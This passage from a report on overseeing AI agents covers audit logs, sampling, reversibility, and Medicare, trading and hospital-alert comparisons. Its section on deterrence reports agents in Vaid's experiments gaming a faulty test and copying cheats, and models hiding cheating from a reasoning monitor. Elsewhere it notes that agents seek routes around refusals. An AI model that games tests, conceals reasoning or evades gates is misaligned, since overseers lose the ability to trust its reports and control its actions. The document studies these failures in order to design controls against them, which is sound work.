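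None of these accounts compares the café with one whose orders pass through a gate, but they suggest which mistakes a gate could catch. A limit of one order per supplier per day would have stopped most of the ten orders, and a limit based on weekly use would have stopped the napkin order. To stop the egg order, a gate would need a record of the kitchen's equipment and how each ingredient has to be cooked, while a barista who saw the order before it went out would have needed to know only that the café had no stove.

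## How review after the fact works

Most of an agent's mistakes are visible only in records, unlike the 120 eggs at Mona's café, which were easy to notice. To find and correct these mistakes, an operator starts by recording what the agent does, and a poor record weakens every later step. The operator then selects cases to review, judges them, undoes or makes up for the harm, and changes the system so that the same mistake doesn't happen again.

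### What a log has to contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two flaws a log can have. It can omit an action, or it can mention the action without enough detail to reconstruct it. For example, if an entry shows that an agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the result, a reviewer can't judge the action.

Reviewers also need a record of the steps around an action. Suppose a gate blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the final email, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging inputs, tool calls, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. Oswal and Cadeddu add that each entry should state which version of the definitions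 was in force, because a later change could alter what the entry seems to mean.

Many systems protect their logs with a *hash chain*. Each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow. However, if the newest entries are missing, the remaining links are still intact and the chain passes verification.

Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, crashed the database behind a gate that logged its own decisions. When the database confirmed entries before saving them to disk, the log lost seven decisions over five runs that the gate had already returned, yet every chain still passed its check. Shaw then made the gate wait until each entry was safely on disk before it answered. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, the log contained every decision that the gate returned. The wait limited one customer to about 58 decisions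 a second on a laptop, far more than a purchasing agent needs.

Even that log did not show which actions had taken place, since an entry marked "allowed" did not prove that an order went out. In 287 cases the gate recorded a decision but the requesting program never received an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the program had stopped waiting.

### Testing whether a log is complete

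To find out what happened, a reviewer needs a second record that the agent doesn't write, preferably from the resource the agent acted on. The retailer could compare its agent's log with the supplier's list of orders to find logged orders that were never placed and any orders missing from the log.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example. A firm states that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's log for March lists three such emails and passes its hash-chain test, but the firm's mail server recorded four from the agent's account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the reviewer can't yet say whether the agent broke the rule.

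One email that the agent definitely sent without approval would disprove the firm's statement. To confirm the statement, the reviewer would need evidence covering every email, which the agent's own log can't provide, however well it is protected. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and false entries. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

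Sometimes both records have gaps. If a trusted system gives every order a consecutive number, the missing numbers reveal the gaps. Otherwise, a reviewer can estimate how many actions appear in neither record with *capture-recapture*, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose the agent's log lists 90 orders, the warehouse has receipts for 80, and 72 orders appear in both. Then 18 appear only in the log and 8 only in the receipts, and the estimated number in neither is

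18 × 8 / 72 = 2,

for a total of 100. The log contains 90 percent of the orders that the warehouse recorded (72 of 80), and the method assumes that it also contains 90 percent of the others.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested an estimation method by replaying recorded agent sessions while stopping and restarting the programs that forwarded the logs. On average, 6.8 percent of actions reached no log. The method combined two activity logs with a record of what had changed by the end of the run. Its 95 percent interval contained the true total in 269 of 277 runs, or 97 percent. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures lowers the success rate to 90 percent.

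With only the two activity logs, the interval contained the true total in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outages had damaged both logs. In a separate simulation, the activity logs lost 20 percent more of the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true total only 19 percent of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so its width gave little sign of the problem. An operator has to check from the system's design that the records fail independently, because the estimate doesn't show whether they do.

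### How many actions to review

Suppose an agent places 60 orders an hour, day and night, and 1 percent break a rule. In a week it places 60 × 24 × 7 = 10,080 orders, so a weekly review that examines all of them finds about 101 violations that have already taken effect.

If reading an order takes five minutes, reading all of them would take 840 hours, so the retailer has to choose a sample. If reviewers pick each order with probability *s*, they miss any one violation with probability 1 − *s* and all *m* violations with probability (1 − *s*)^*m*. The chance of finding at least one is

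1 − (1 − *s*)^*m*.

| Violations in the week | 2% sample | 10% sample | 30% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| 101 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Reading a 2 percent sample takes about 17 hours a week. If there are 101 violations, the sample has an 87 percent chance of revealing at least one, assuming that reviewers recognise every violation they read. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 64 percent. The sample will contain only about two of the violations, so reviewers still have to find the other 99. Sampling is nearly useless against a single disastrous order, because the sample has only a 2 percent chance of including it.

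The retailer could instead review every order above a certain value, every order that a rule flags, and a random sample of the rest. Targeted selection finds more violations per hour of work, but only the random sample gives a fair estimate of how common violations are, because it includes orders that nobody had a reason to suspect.

Problems can go unnoticed for much longer than a week. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their own employers. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and 43 percent came to light through a tip. At organisations that actively monitored their data, the median fraud lasted 9 months and the median loss was $70,000, compared with 16 months and $150,000 at those that didn't.

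These differences are correlations, and organisations that monitor their data may also be better managed in other ways. Each investigator described only the largest case they had recently handled, and the data exclude frauds that nobody discovered. The figures also do not apply directly to AI agents. The perpetrators tried to conceal 89 percent of the frauds, whereas an agent's ordinary mistake may be in plain view, though it can still go unnoticed if it looks like a normal order.

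### Judging from incomplete records

A reviewer who has picked a case may not have all the facts. Garg, Jia and Datta (2011), in *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs*, deal with this by letting each condition in a policy be true, false or unknown. Their algorithm takes a log *L* and a policy φ, settles every condition it can, and returns the rest as a *residual policy* φ′:

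reduce(*L*, φ) = φ′.

When the log grows, the algorithm needs to check only the residual policy. Garg and colleagues proved that any longer version of the log satisfies the original policy exactly when it satisfies the residual one.

Suppose the retailer's policy requires a $12,000 order to have a manager's approval, be delivered within 30 days, and have a reasonable price. The agent places the order on 1 March, and the review runs on 12 March.

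| Condition | Evidence on 12 March | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's approval | Approval in the log | True |
| Delivery within 30 days | Goods not yet here | Unknown until they arrive or 31 March passes |
| Reasonable price | Price and three quotes | Unknown until a person judges |

The residual policy is that the goods arrive by 31 March and the price is reasonable. If the approval were missing from a log known to be complete, the order would fail at once. If the retailer had lost the log for that hour, it would be unknown whether anyone approved the order, because the gap doesn't prove that nobody did. Reporting a violation would then be a mistake, although losing the log is a separate fault. Nian and colleagues point out that nobody can decide a rule from a log that never includes a field the rule depends on.

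Garg and colleagues applied their method to HIPAA, the US health privacy law, which has 84 clauses about sending patients' information. They estimated that software could settle every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80 percent of the conditions in another 24. A person must judge the other conditions, such as whether a hospital believed that a death was suspicious. The same algorithm can check each event as it happens if the policy has no such conditions and no future deadlines, and if all the relevant past logs are available. Software can therefore also check such rules before an action executes, which leaves reviewers more time for questions of judgement.

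### Undoing the harm

An operator can sometimes reverse an action by restoring what was there before, such as a deleted record. Otherwise, the operator can only compensate with a new action, such as returning goods for a partial refund or sending a correction to everyone who received a wrong email. Goujon, an IBM engineer, proposes in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) that every act an agent carries out on its own should be reversible. Taken strictly, this would stop an agent from sending any email without a person's approval, because an email can't be undone once the recipient has read it.

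Correcting a wrong stock figure doesn't cancel the orders that an agent placed because of it. The reviewer has to trace which later actions relied on the mistake, and needs a log that shows what data the agent used for each decision.

How often to review should depend on how long an action can be reversed. Suppose the supplier lets the retailer cancel orders free of charge for 24 hours. Of the 101 bad orders that a weekly review finds, only about 14 are less than a day old, so it is too late to cancel the other 87 free of charge. Reviewing every 12 hours does not reduce the number of bad orders sent, but it allows the retailer to cancel all of them in time, provided that it examines every order and acts on the results immediately.

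Organisations often recover little of their money after a long delay. In ACFE's cases, 56 percent of organisations recovered nothing, 29 percent recovered part of their loss, and 15 percent recovered everything. These figures probably understate what a company could recover from an ordinary purchasing mistake, because a supplier that wants to keep the retailer's business may be more cooperative than a thief.

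### Finding problems that the rules miss

Besides delayed results such as sales and returns, reviewers can look for patterns across months. The retailer's approval rule adds up orders over seven days, so an agent that spends $6,000 every eight days never triggers it. In 90 days, the agent could place 12 such orders, worth $72,000 in total, without a manager's approval. A reviewer with a list of the quarter's orders could easily see the pattern.

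A reviewer can also notice that a rule is missing, such as one against buying ingredients that the staff at Mona's café can't cook. Refused actions help with this. Oswal and Cadeddu's system blocks any type of action that nobody has defined and lists it for the operator, who can decide whether to allow it and on what terms. The list has one row per action type, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise fill it with thousands of identical entries.

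To measure the gate's errors, reviewers need a sample of actions it allowed and another of actions it refused. The allowed actions reveal missed violations, and that sample must be large when violations are rare. If reviewers find no violations in 300 allowed orders, a true rate of 1 percent is still barely plausible, because the chance of finding none at that rate is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At 60 orders an hour, a 1 percent rate would mean about 100 violations a week.

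Reviewers can find false blocks in the second sample, such as the airline baggage gate's 40 wrong refusals out of 42. But they can't see what would have happened if the gate had allowed a refused order. For cheap purchases that are easy to return, the retailer could let a few randomly chosen refused orders go ahead and compare the results.

The findings matter only if someone acts on them. In ACFE's cases, 80 percent of the organisations changed their controls after discovering the fraud. Before the retailer adds a new rule to its gate, it can run the rule on old logs, as the *NOMOS* compiler does, and count the good orders the rule would have refused.

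### What deters an AI agent

Review can also prevent violations if people expect to be caught. An employee who steals may be fired, and penalties can change how organisations behave, as Medicare audits and lawsuits have done with hospitals. ACFE's data are consistent with deterrence but don't prove it. Organisations that held surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 at the others, but they also detected fraud twice as fast, which could account for much of the difference.

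It is unclear how sanctions would deter an AI agent, and if the operator shuts it down, a new copy can start with the same model and no memory of what happened. Liability can still deter the companies that build and run agents, and may lead them to improve their gates and review actions more carefully. To change the agent's own behaviour, the operator has to retrain the model or change the information it receives.

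Retraining a model to stop cheating can teach it to hide the cheating, which makes later review harder. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, cites research that penalised a model in training whenever a monitor detected cheating in its written reasoning. Under strong pressure to score well, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

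Vaid's experiments tested whether information about a rejected cheat would discourage other agents from cheating. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for it was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

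Only 7 percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. In another experiment, some agents also saw a line in the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. The line reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. This experiment is the closest thing in the study to a test of deterrence, but it can't isolate the effect of the penalty because the line also mentioned the reversal.

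Vaid also had an AI reviewer read each submission before other agents saw it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34 percent) cheated too. The experiment had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen a cheat, so it's unclear how many of the 59 were copying. In the other experiments, the same model's cheating rate when it hadn't seen a cheat ranged from zero to 44 percent, and was highest when agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

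A rejected cheat may spread because other agents can still learn from it how to pass the test. A person who reads that a colleague was fired for fraud also learns how the fraud worked, but has a reason not to try it. The agents in the experiment had no comparable reason because they faced no penalty.

Warnings worked better when they arrived early. In one experiment, the record did not label a cheat as accepted or rejected, and 61 of 80 agents cheated when they had no warning. That number fell to 12 when one honest teammate had warned them about the faulty test, and to 2 after two warnings. Once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning.

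The choice of model made an even larger difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may not apply to agents that buy goods or move money.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and suggests studying whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading. An operator could remove them without losing evidence by keeping rejected work in an audit log that only reviewers can read.

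## Comparisons from Medicare billing, stock trading and hospital orders

No trial has yet compared checking an AI agent's actions before they execute with competent later review of the same agent's work. The closest comparison comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. For years Medicare paid ambulance companies first and left prosecutors to pursue the dishonest ones. It then began to require approval in advance, in some states earlier than in others, which let economists measure the effect. Stock trading and hospital prescribing provide evidence about checks that are missing, too weak or too strict.

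### Ambulance rides to dialysis

People with kidney failure usually need dialysis, a treatment that cleans the blood, three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only if the patient has no other safe way to travel. *Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) reports that Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency dialysis rides between 2003 and 2017, or about $205 a ride. Many of the passengers did not qualify, and prosecutors alleged that some companies paid patients to ride.

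The government at first relied on "pay and chase", in which Medicare paid the claims and the Justice Department could go to court later. A criminal case might lead to prison, and a civil case could seek up to three times the money. The researchers found 43 criminal and 26 civil cases over dialysis rides.

In December 2014 Medicare began to require prior authorisation for repeated ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Ambulance companies had to send documents showing the patient's medical need and get approval before Medicare would pay. Medicare extended the requirement to five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016, and to the rest of the country by August 2022. One approval covers many rides, and a patient's first three rides in 30 days need none. Prior authorisation therefore resembles a permission granted on evidence and renewed from time to time more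 than a check on every action.

A plain before-and-after comparison could mistake a national trend for the effect of the rule. Because the rule started at different times, the researchers could compare districts that had it with districts that did not, in the same month. In simplified form, they estimated

log(payments in district *d* in month *t*) = α_d + α_t + β × (1 if the rule is in force, otherwise 0),

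where α_d is the district's usual level, α_t is whatever affected all districts that month, and β is the effect of the rule. They measured β over the two years after the rule began. They then used the same method for lawsuits, with the first criminal or civil case in a district as the starting date.

| Change in the district | Payments | Rides | Range for payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required before payment | −68% | −60% | 36% to 84% lower |
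| First criminal case | −19% | −24% | From 34% lower to no change |
| First civil case | −4% | +3% | From 23% lower to 19% higher |

The last column gives 95 percent intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors. The 68 percent figure is for payments, although the paper's introduction gives it for rides. The paper's estimate for rides corresponds to 60 percent.

Medicare chose the first three states because their rates of ambulance claims were especially high, so some of the 70 percent fall in payments there might have happened anyway. But payments also fell by 66 percent in the states that joined in 2016, which resembled the comparison states much more closely.

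The finding of "no effect" after civil cases is uncertain, because the data can't exclude a drop as large as the one after criminal cases. But the finding is consistent with Medicare's payments to the accused companies, which fell almost to zero after criminal charges and barely changed after civil complaints.

Lawsuits were possible everywhere throughout the period, so the study measures what happened when Medicare added approvals to a system that already had lawsuits, and what happened when prosecutors brought a case. It can't show how approvals would have worked with no threat of prosecution.

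### Why approval in advance did more

Eliason and colleagues explain the difference with a dishonest company's calculation. Fraud pays if

G > P_crim × F_crim + P_civ × F_civ,

where G is the gain, each P is the chance of a criminal or civil case, and each F is the resulting penalty. Both chances were small. The researchers estimate that about 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014, of which 2.4 percent faced a criminal case and 3.8 percent a civil one.

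The financial penalties were also smaller than they looked, because a company can't pay more than it has. In 27 cases where the researchers could find out what the government recovered, it had collected about half of what defendants owed, and in 11 of them less than a fifth. The expected financial cost of fraud was about $72,000 per company, while the companies that prosecutors pursued had received an average of $5.4 million from Medicare. Criminal cases may have had more effect because a company's owner can't avoid prison by emptying its bank account.

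Approval in advance reduces G itself. In the first year of its advance-approval rule, Medicare approved only 35 percent of requests, and later between 57 and 66 percent. The share of submitted claims that it refused also rose, from 5.7 percent before the rule to 22.7 percent in January 2015. Among companies that left the business when the rule began, the refusal rate rose from 8.1 to 52.5 percent.

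The approvals were cheap to run. Medicare's chief actuary put the cost of a nationwide programme at $38.1 million in the first year and $28.6 million a year after that. The researchers estimate that payments in the pilot states fell by more than $300 million in two years, and that requiring approval from 2003 onwards would have saved $4.8 billion. In Eliason and colleagues' 2024 manuscript, the paperwork costs at most 8.1 percent of the reduction in spending, even under extreme assumptions.

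Lawsuits may have paid for themselves too. A case cost the government an estimated $250,000 to $300,000, and the 27 cases with known recoveries brought in an average of almost $1.2 million each. That is about four times the cost, though the cost estimate is probably too low because it leaves out some of the investigators' budgets. An operator who judged review only by the money it recovered would have called these lawsuits a success even though the fraud continued.

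### What happened to the patients

Harm to patients could outweigh the money saved by refusing rides. Eliason and colleagues looked for missed dialysis sessions, hospital stays and deaths in the year after the rule began, and found no evidence of harm.

The evidence is strongest for the number of dialysis sessions. Patients averaged about 12 a month, and the data rule out a fall of 0.6 percent or more. The estimate for deaths is less precise. About 99 in every 10,000 dialysis patients died each month, and the estimated change was 4 more, with a 95 percent interval from 8 fewer to 15 more. Most dialysis patients never took an ambulance, so this average could hide harm to the few who did. A second analysis therefore covered only patients who had taken at least 100 rides before the rule. It also showed no sign of harm, but with fewer patients its estimate for deaths was even less precise.

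Before the rule, the median passenger rode in six different months of a two-year period, and afterwards the median was three. Patients who still travelled by ambulance were more likely to die in the same month, which suggests that the approvals went to sicker people, as one would hope.

### What an operator can take from the ambulance study

Part of the 68 percent came from Medicare refusing to pay. That part should carry over to AI agents, because money that was never paid out doesn't have to be recovered, whether a person or an AI agent requested it.

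Another part came from people who noticed that the scheme no longer worked. The number of companies offering these rides fell by about 25 percent, and the share of refused claims declined after its initial jump because some companies stopped sending claims that would fail. The study doesn't measure the two parts separately. A purchasing agent has no profits to protect and won't leave the business. If it keeps proposing bad orders, the gate has to refuse each one until somebody corrects the model, its data or its instructions.

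Specialists read the medical documents and turned down most requests in the first year, whereas Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request. The study is therefore better evidence for escalating requests to a trained person than for an automatic gate. It also concerns regular trips that companies could plan in advance. Emergency rides needed no approval, and their number did not change.

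### Audits of hospital stays

Review after payment can work much better than the ambulance lawsuits did. In *Monitoring for Waste*, Shi (2024) found that Medicare saved $24 to $29 for each dollar it spent on a programme in which private firms checked hospital bills it had already paid.

The auditors looked for patients who had not needed to stay in hospital. Software flagged suspicious claims, and then a nurse or a medical billing specialist usually read the patient's file. If the stay was unnecessary, Medicare took the payment back, and the audit firm kept 9 to 12.5 percent of it. At the programme's peak, auditors examined 4 percent of all Medicare hospital admissions.

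Auditors choose hospitals where they expect to find errors, so comparing heavily audited hospitals with others would mix up cause and effect. Four firms each covered their own part of the country, and some audited far more than others, so Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a boundary. Shi also predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, which removed the effect of the hospital's own record.

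Hospitals where auditors checked one percentage point more of admissions in 2011 had 1.9 percent fewer admissions by 2012. The average reduction over 2011 to 2015 was 1.5 percent, which is not statistically significant. Stays of two days or less, the kind Medicare had complained about, showed a larger and clearer drop.

| For each extra percentage point audited, per hospital, to 2015 | Amount |
|---|---|
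| Fees to the audit firms | $88,000 |
| Payments taken back | $232,000 to $721,000 |
| Payments taken back, plus admissions that never happened | $2.08 million to $2.57 million |
| Hospitals' own compliance costs | $455,000 |

The ranges arise because Medicare later offered to return part of the money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. Dividing the last two savings figures by the fees gives the return of $24 to $29 per dollar. The payments taken back would have covered the fees two and a half to eight times over, even if no hospital had changed its behaviour. Adding the hospitals' costs to the fees lowers the return to between $4 and $5 per dollar.

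To test whether these audits harmed patients, Shi used a 2013 rule that protected any stay spanning two midnights from them. Someone who reaches the emergency department at 11:30 pm passes the first midnight within half an hour, while someone who arrives at 12:30 am waits almost a day for it. Hospitals therefore faced a higher risk of audit for admitting the second patient.

In Florida, the admission rate for patients who arrived after midnight fell by 0.7 percentage points compared with earlier arrivals. Hospitals kept these patients under observation instead, and they were no more likely to return within 30 days. This was true even of moderately ill patients, whose chance of admission fell by up to 25 percent. The data do not include deaths, so the test could miss an increase in them.

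### How both results can be right

The two studies looked at very different kinds of review.

| | Ambulance lawsuits | Hospital audits |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of review | 2.4% (criminal) and 3.8% (civil) of suspect companies in eight years | 4% of admissions at the peak |
| Who decides | A court | Usually a nurse or billing specialist, with a right of appeal |
| Money recovered | About half of what 27 defendants owed | The whole payment for an unnecessary stay |
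| Who is under review | Small companies that can spend the money and close | Hospitals that will go on billing Medicare |
| Typical fault | Deliberate fraud | Often a doubtful decision or an honest mistake |

Reviewing claims afterwards had little effect where it was rare, slow and unable to recover the money, but much more where it was routine and the hospital was still there to repay. Neither study compares approval in advance with routine audits of the same claims, so the ambulance result doesn't show that approval in advance would work better than frequent, inexpensive review.

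The hospital audits also led to checks before admission. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while staff are still deciding whether to admit. A one-percentage-point increase in the audit rate raised the share of hospitals installing or upgrading this software in 2012 by 2.2 percentage points. Hospitals that already had the software accounted for most of the response to the two-midnight rule. Administrative costs rose for about a year and then returned to normal, while admissions stayed low even after Medicare cut back the audits. The software was still in place, and hospitals knew that auditors could look back three years.

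Between 72 and 89 percent of Medicare's savings came from admissions that hospitals no longer made. Companies that run AI agents might respond similarly, since they would have a reason to buy a gate if customers or regulators reclaimed the cost of every bad order. The agent itself has no such reason, and it is doubtful that anything deters an AI agent. An operator who reviews its own agent would therefore have to change the agent or its checks to get the larger saving. An operator who only recovers the money would get the smaller part, which was 11 to 28 percent in Medicare's case.

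### Checks before an order reaches the stock market

A Medicare claim can wait for someone to read it, but a trading program may send more than a thousand orders in a second. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule for brokers that send orders to an exchange. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what the rule requires and how one large broker violated it.

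A broker must have controls reasonably designed to stop orders from entering the market if they would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also stop orders with an erroneous price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Some of these checks depend on earlier orders, since they cover orders in total or over a short period. At least once a year, the broker must also review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

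Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in listed US shares. One of its routers, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS went wrong in these steps.

1. In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work.
2. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still started the old function.
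3. That function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted filled shares, and had not tested the old function again. It now kept sending orders without end.
4. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into millions, and 4 million trades went through. Knight was left with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them.

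Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### Where Knight's checks were

Knight did check orders before execution, but its main checks for erroneous orders came before the router, and the fault was inside the router. The customers' orders were perfectly good when they passed. The SEC suggests a control that compares what leaves the router with what entered it. For each customer order, the test could be as simple as

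shares already bought + shares still on order + new order ≤ shares the customer asked for.

Another part of Knight's system had the necessary information, a record that the customers' orders were complete, but nothing passed it to the router. The router did apply one limit, on price, but it did not cover these 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened.

Knight's unwanted trades also collected in an account with a $2 million cap, but no software connected the cap to the orders going out. Senior staff watched the account grow on a monitoring screen that showed positions only after trades had happened. The screen produced no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy.

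Staff had several chances to avoid the loss through review. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and the disabled function. Nobody had acted on the emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. The emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not usually read them.

Ten months earlier, Knight had lost almost $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data in the live market. The firm fixed that fault and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders. The formal reviews required by the rule also missed the gap in controls after the router. Reviewers had spent much of their time completing the list of existing controls.

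While the router was still trading, staff also made the loss larger by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then began to run the old function as well. Knight had no written instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system.

Of these cases, trading applies most directly to AI agents. The router was a program, so the threat of lost income or prosecution could not deter it, and it could do damage in a minute that a reviewer would need more than an hour to understand. An operator whose agent passes orders to other software, which then splits, repeats or forwards them, has the same reason to check orders at the last point before they leave its systems. For example, the retailer's gate might approve one order for 150 cartons, and a faulty ordering tool might then send it forty times.

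The comparison is limited because an order for shares always has a price and a quantity that a program can test, whereas an agent's email to a supplier may commit the company to something without containing a number. Enforcement cases also record failures but don't count the bad orders that brokers' checks stopped or the good orders they refused, so we can't use them to measure how much the rule has improved control.

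### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London-based securities business meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistyped and created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's hard limits blocked $255 billion of it, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the firm in May 2024. The other $189 billion went to a program that sells shares gradually over the day. The program had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges when the trader cancelled the order.

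For the part of the order that went through, the system only gave the trader warnings. A pop-up window contained 711 messages, and the trader could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. No hard limit rejected the whole order, although it was more than 7,000 times the intended size. A limit on the order's total size would not have required assessing the individual shares.

The trader's correction was useful only because the program released the order gradually. Less than 1 percent of the $189 billion had reached the market by the time of the cancellation. An operator can get the same protection by having an agent make a large purchase in stages, which gives a reviewer time to stop the rest.

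### Hard stops on prescriptions

Citigroup would have done better with fewer warnings and more blocks. Hospitals have tried this with prescriptions, and the results show that blocks can have drawbacks. When a doctor orders a drug by computer, the software can display an alert that the doctor may override, or refuse the order, which is called a hard stop.

Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* that clinicians overrode about 53 percent of alerts. The researchers judged about half of those overrides appropriate. At those rates, a hospital that turned every alert into a hard stop would refuse an acceptable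 prescription for at least a quarter of alerts.

*Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) describes a randomised trial of a stop on orders combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic can strengthen its effect enough to cause serious bleeding. The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals either to a stop that they could not simply click past or to usual practice.

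With the stop in place, clinicians dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57 percent), compared with 20 of 148 (14 percent) in the other group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two with the antibiotic and two with warfarin.

Four delays are too few to weigh against the bleeding that the stop may have prevented, and the trial's main outcome was what clinicians ordered rather than how patients fared. Still, the result shows that a medically sound rule can do harm when applied to an urgent exception. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed later work in *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems*. Hard stops usually changed practice as intended, but some studies also reported delays and staff working around the stop.

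Both problems have already appeared with AI agents, which also look for other routes after a refusal. An agent's software can make it read the reason for every refusal, which a tired doctor might not do. But the doctor has examined the patient, may know something the record omits, and can phone a pharmacist to argue the case. An agent often has only the data that the gate has already used, so its objection adds little, and a person has to recognise the exception. If the retailer's agent were ordering medicine for a clinic, a hard stop would need someone on call who could release an urgent order within minutes.

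## Deciding what to check and what to review

Few operators can practically hold every action for a careful check, or let every mistake happen and repair it later. People who design controls for AI agents disagree about whether to rely on checks beforehand or review afterwards, partly because they are thinking of different kinds of actions.

### Where designers disagree

Kaptein and colleagues prioritize checking actions before they execute and treat later evaluation as a fallback. An opinion article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, argues that an audit trail alone isn't enough to control an AI system. In its example, an internal assistant retrieves documents that the employee using it isn't cleared to read, and only a check before the assistant answers can remove the restricted parts. The article concedes that checks which intervene too readily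 make the system less useful and less trusted. It also accepts that some controls can run afterwards, but gives no rule for deciding which.

Other designers would rather improve the agent's decisions, so that a gate has less to stop. Some of the trials support this approach. Training helped the Beer Game agents more than a spending cap did, and the airline gate made no difference to a newer model that rarely broke the rules. But a better model still can't act on facts it doesn't have, such as that a manager withdrew an approval a minute ago.

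An operator can also improve the design around the agent. In *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), an exchange on a European Commission forum, Remy Wehrung considers an agent that can read, export and delete data. Before anyone builds a gate to detect dangerous sequences of actions, he wants the operator to justify giving the agent all three permissions. Henri Sirkkavaara, who promotes an open-source tool for checking agents' actions, replies that outsiders can't test such a justification without a record of what the agent did. He adds that a designer's good intentions are not enough, because prompt injection works by defeating them.

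Wehrung also warns that checking everything leads to "perpetual prior authorization", which would remove much of what makes agents useful. He notes that nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes as they type. Sirkkavaara answers that banks do score every transaction as it happens and send a small share to people for review. Both can be right, because a bank can check payments automatically and still judge its staff's work afterwards. They eventually agree that design, checks and later evidence depend on one another.

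The hospital trial that delayed treatment for four patients is better evidence that rigid checks can hold up actions that should go ahead. People may also stop using their judgement when checks ask for their approval too often. Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given a long text under time pressure may simply approve the action, and that an attacker could lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look harmless. They therefore want the check before execution to determine when a person is needed and what information that person receives.

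### Safety rules and lawsuits

Economists have studied a similar choice in accident law, where the state can set safety rules in advance or let victims sue afterwards. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identifies four factors that decide which works better. Each has a rough equivalent for an operator choosing between checks and review.

| Factor | Rules in advance do better when | Checks before execution do better when |
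|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The authority knows more about the risk than the party does | The gate has the facts that settle the question |
| Ability to pay | The party could not pay for the harm | The operator could not recover the loss |
| Chance of a lawsuit | The party would probably escape one | Reviewers would probably miss the error |
| Administrative cost | Prevention is cheaper than lawsuits | Checking is cheaper than finding and repairing errors |

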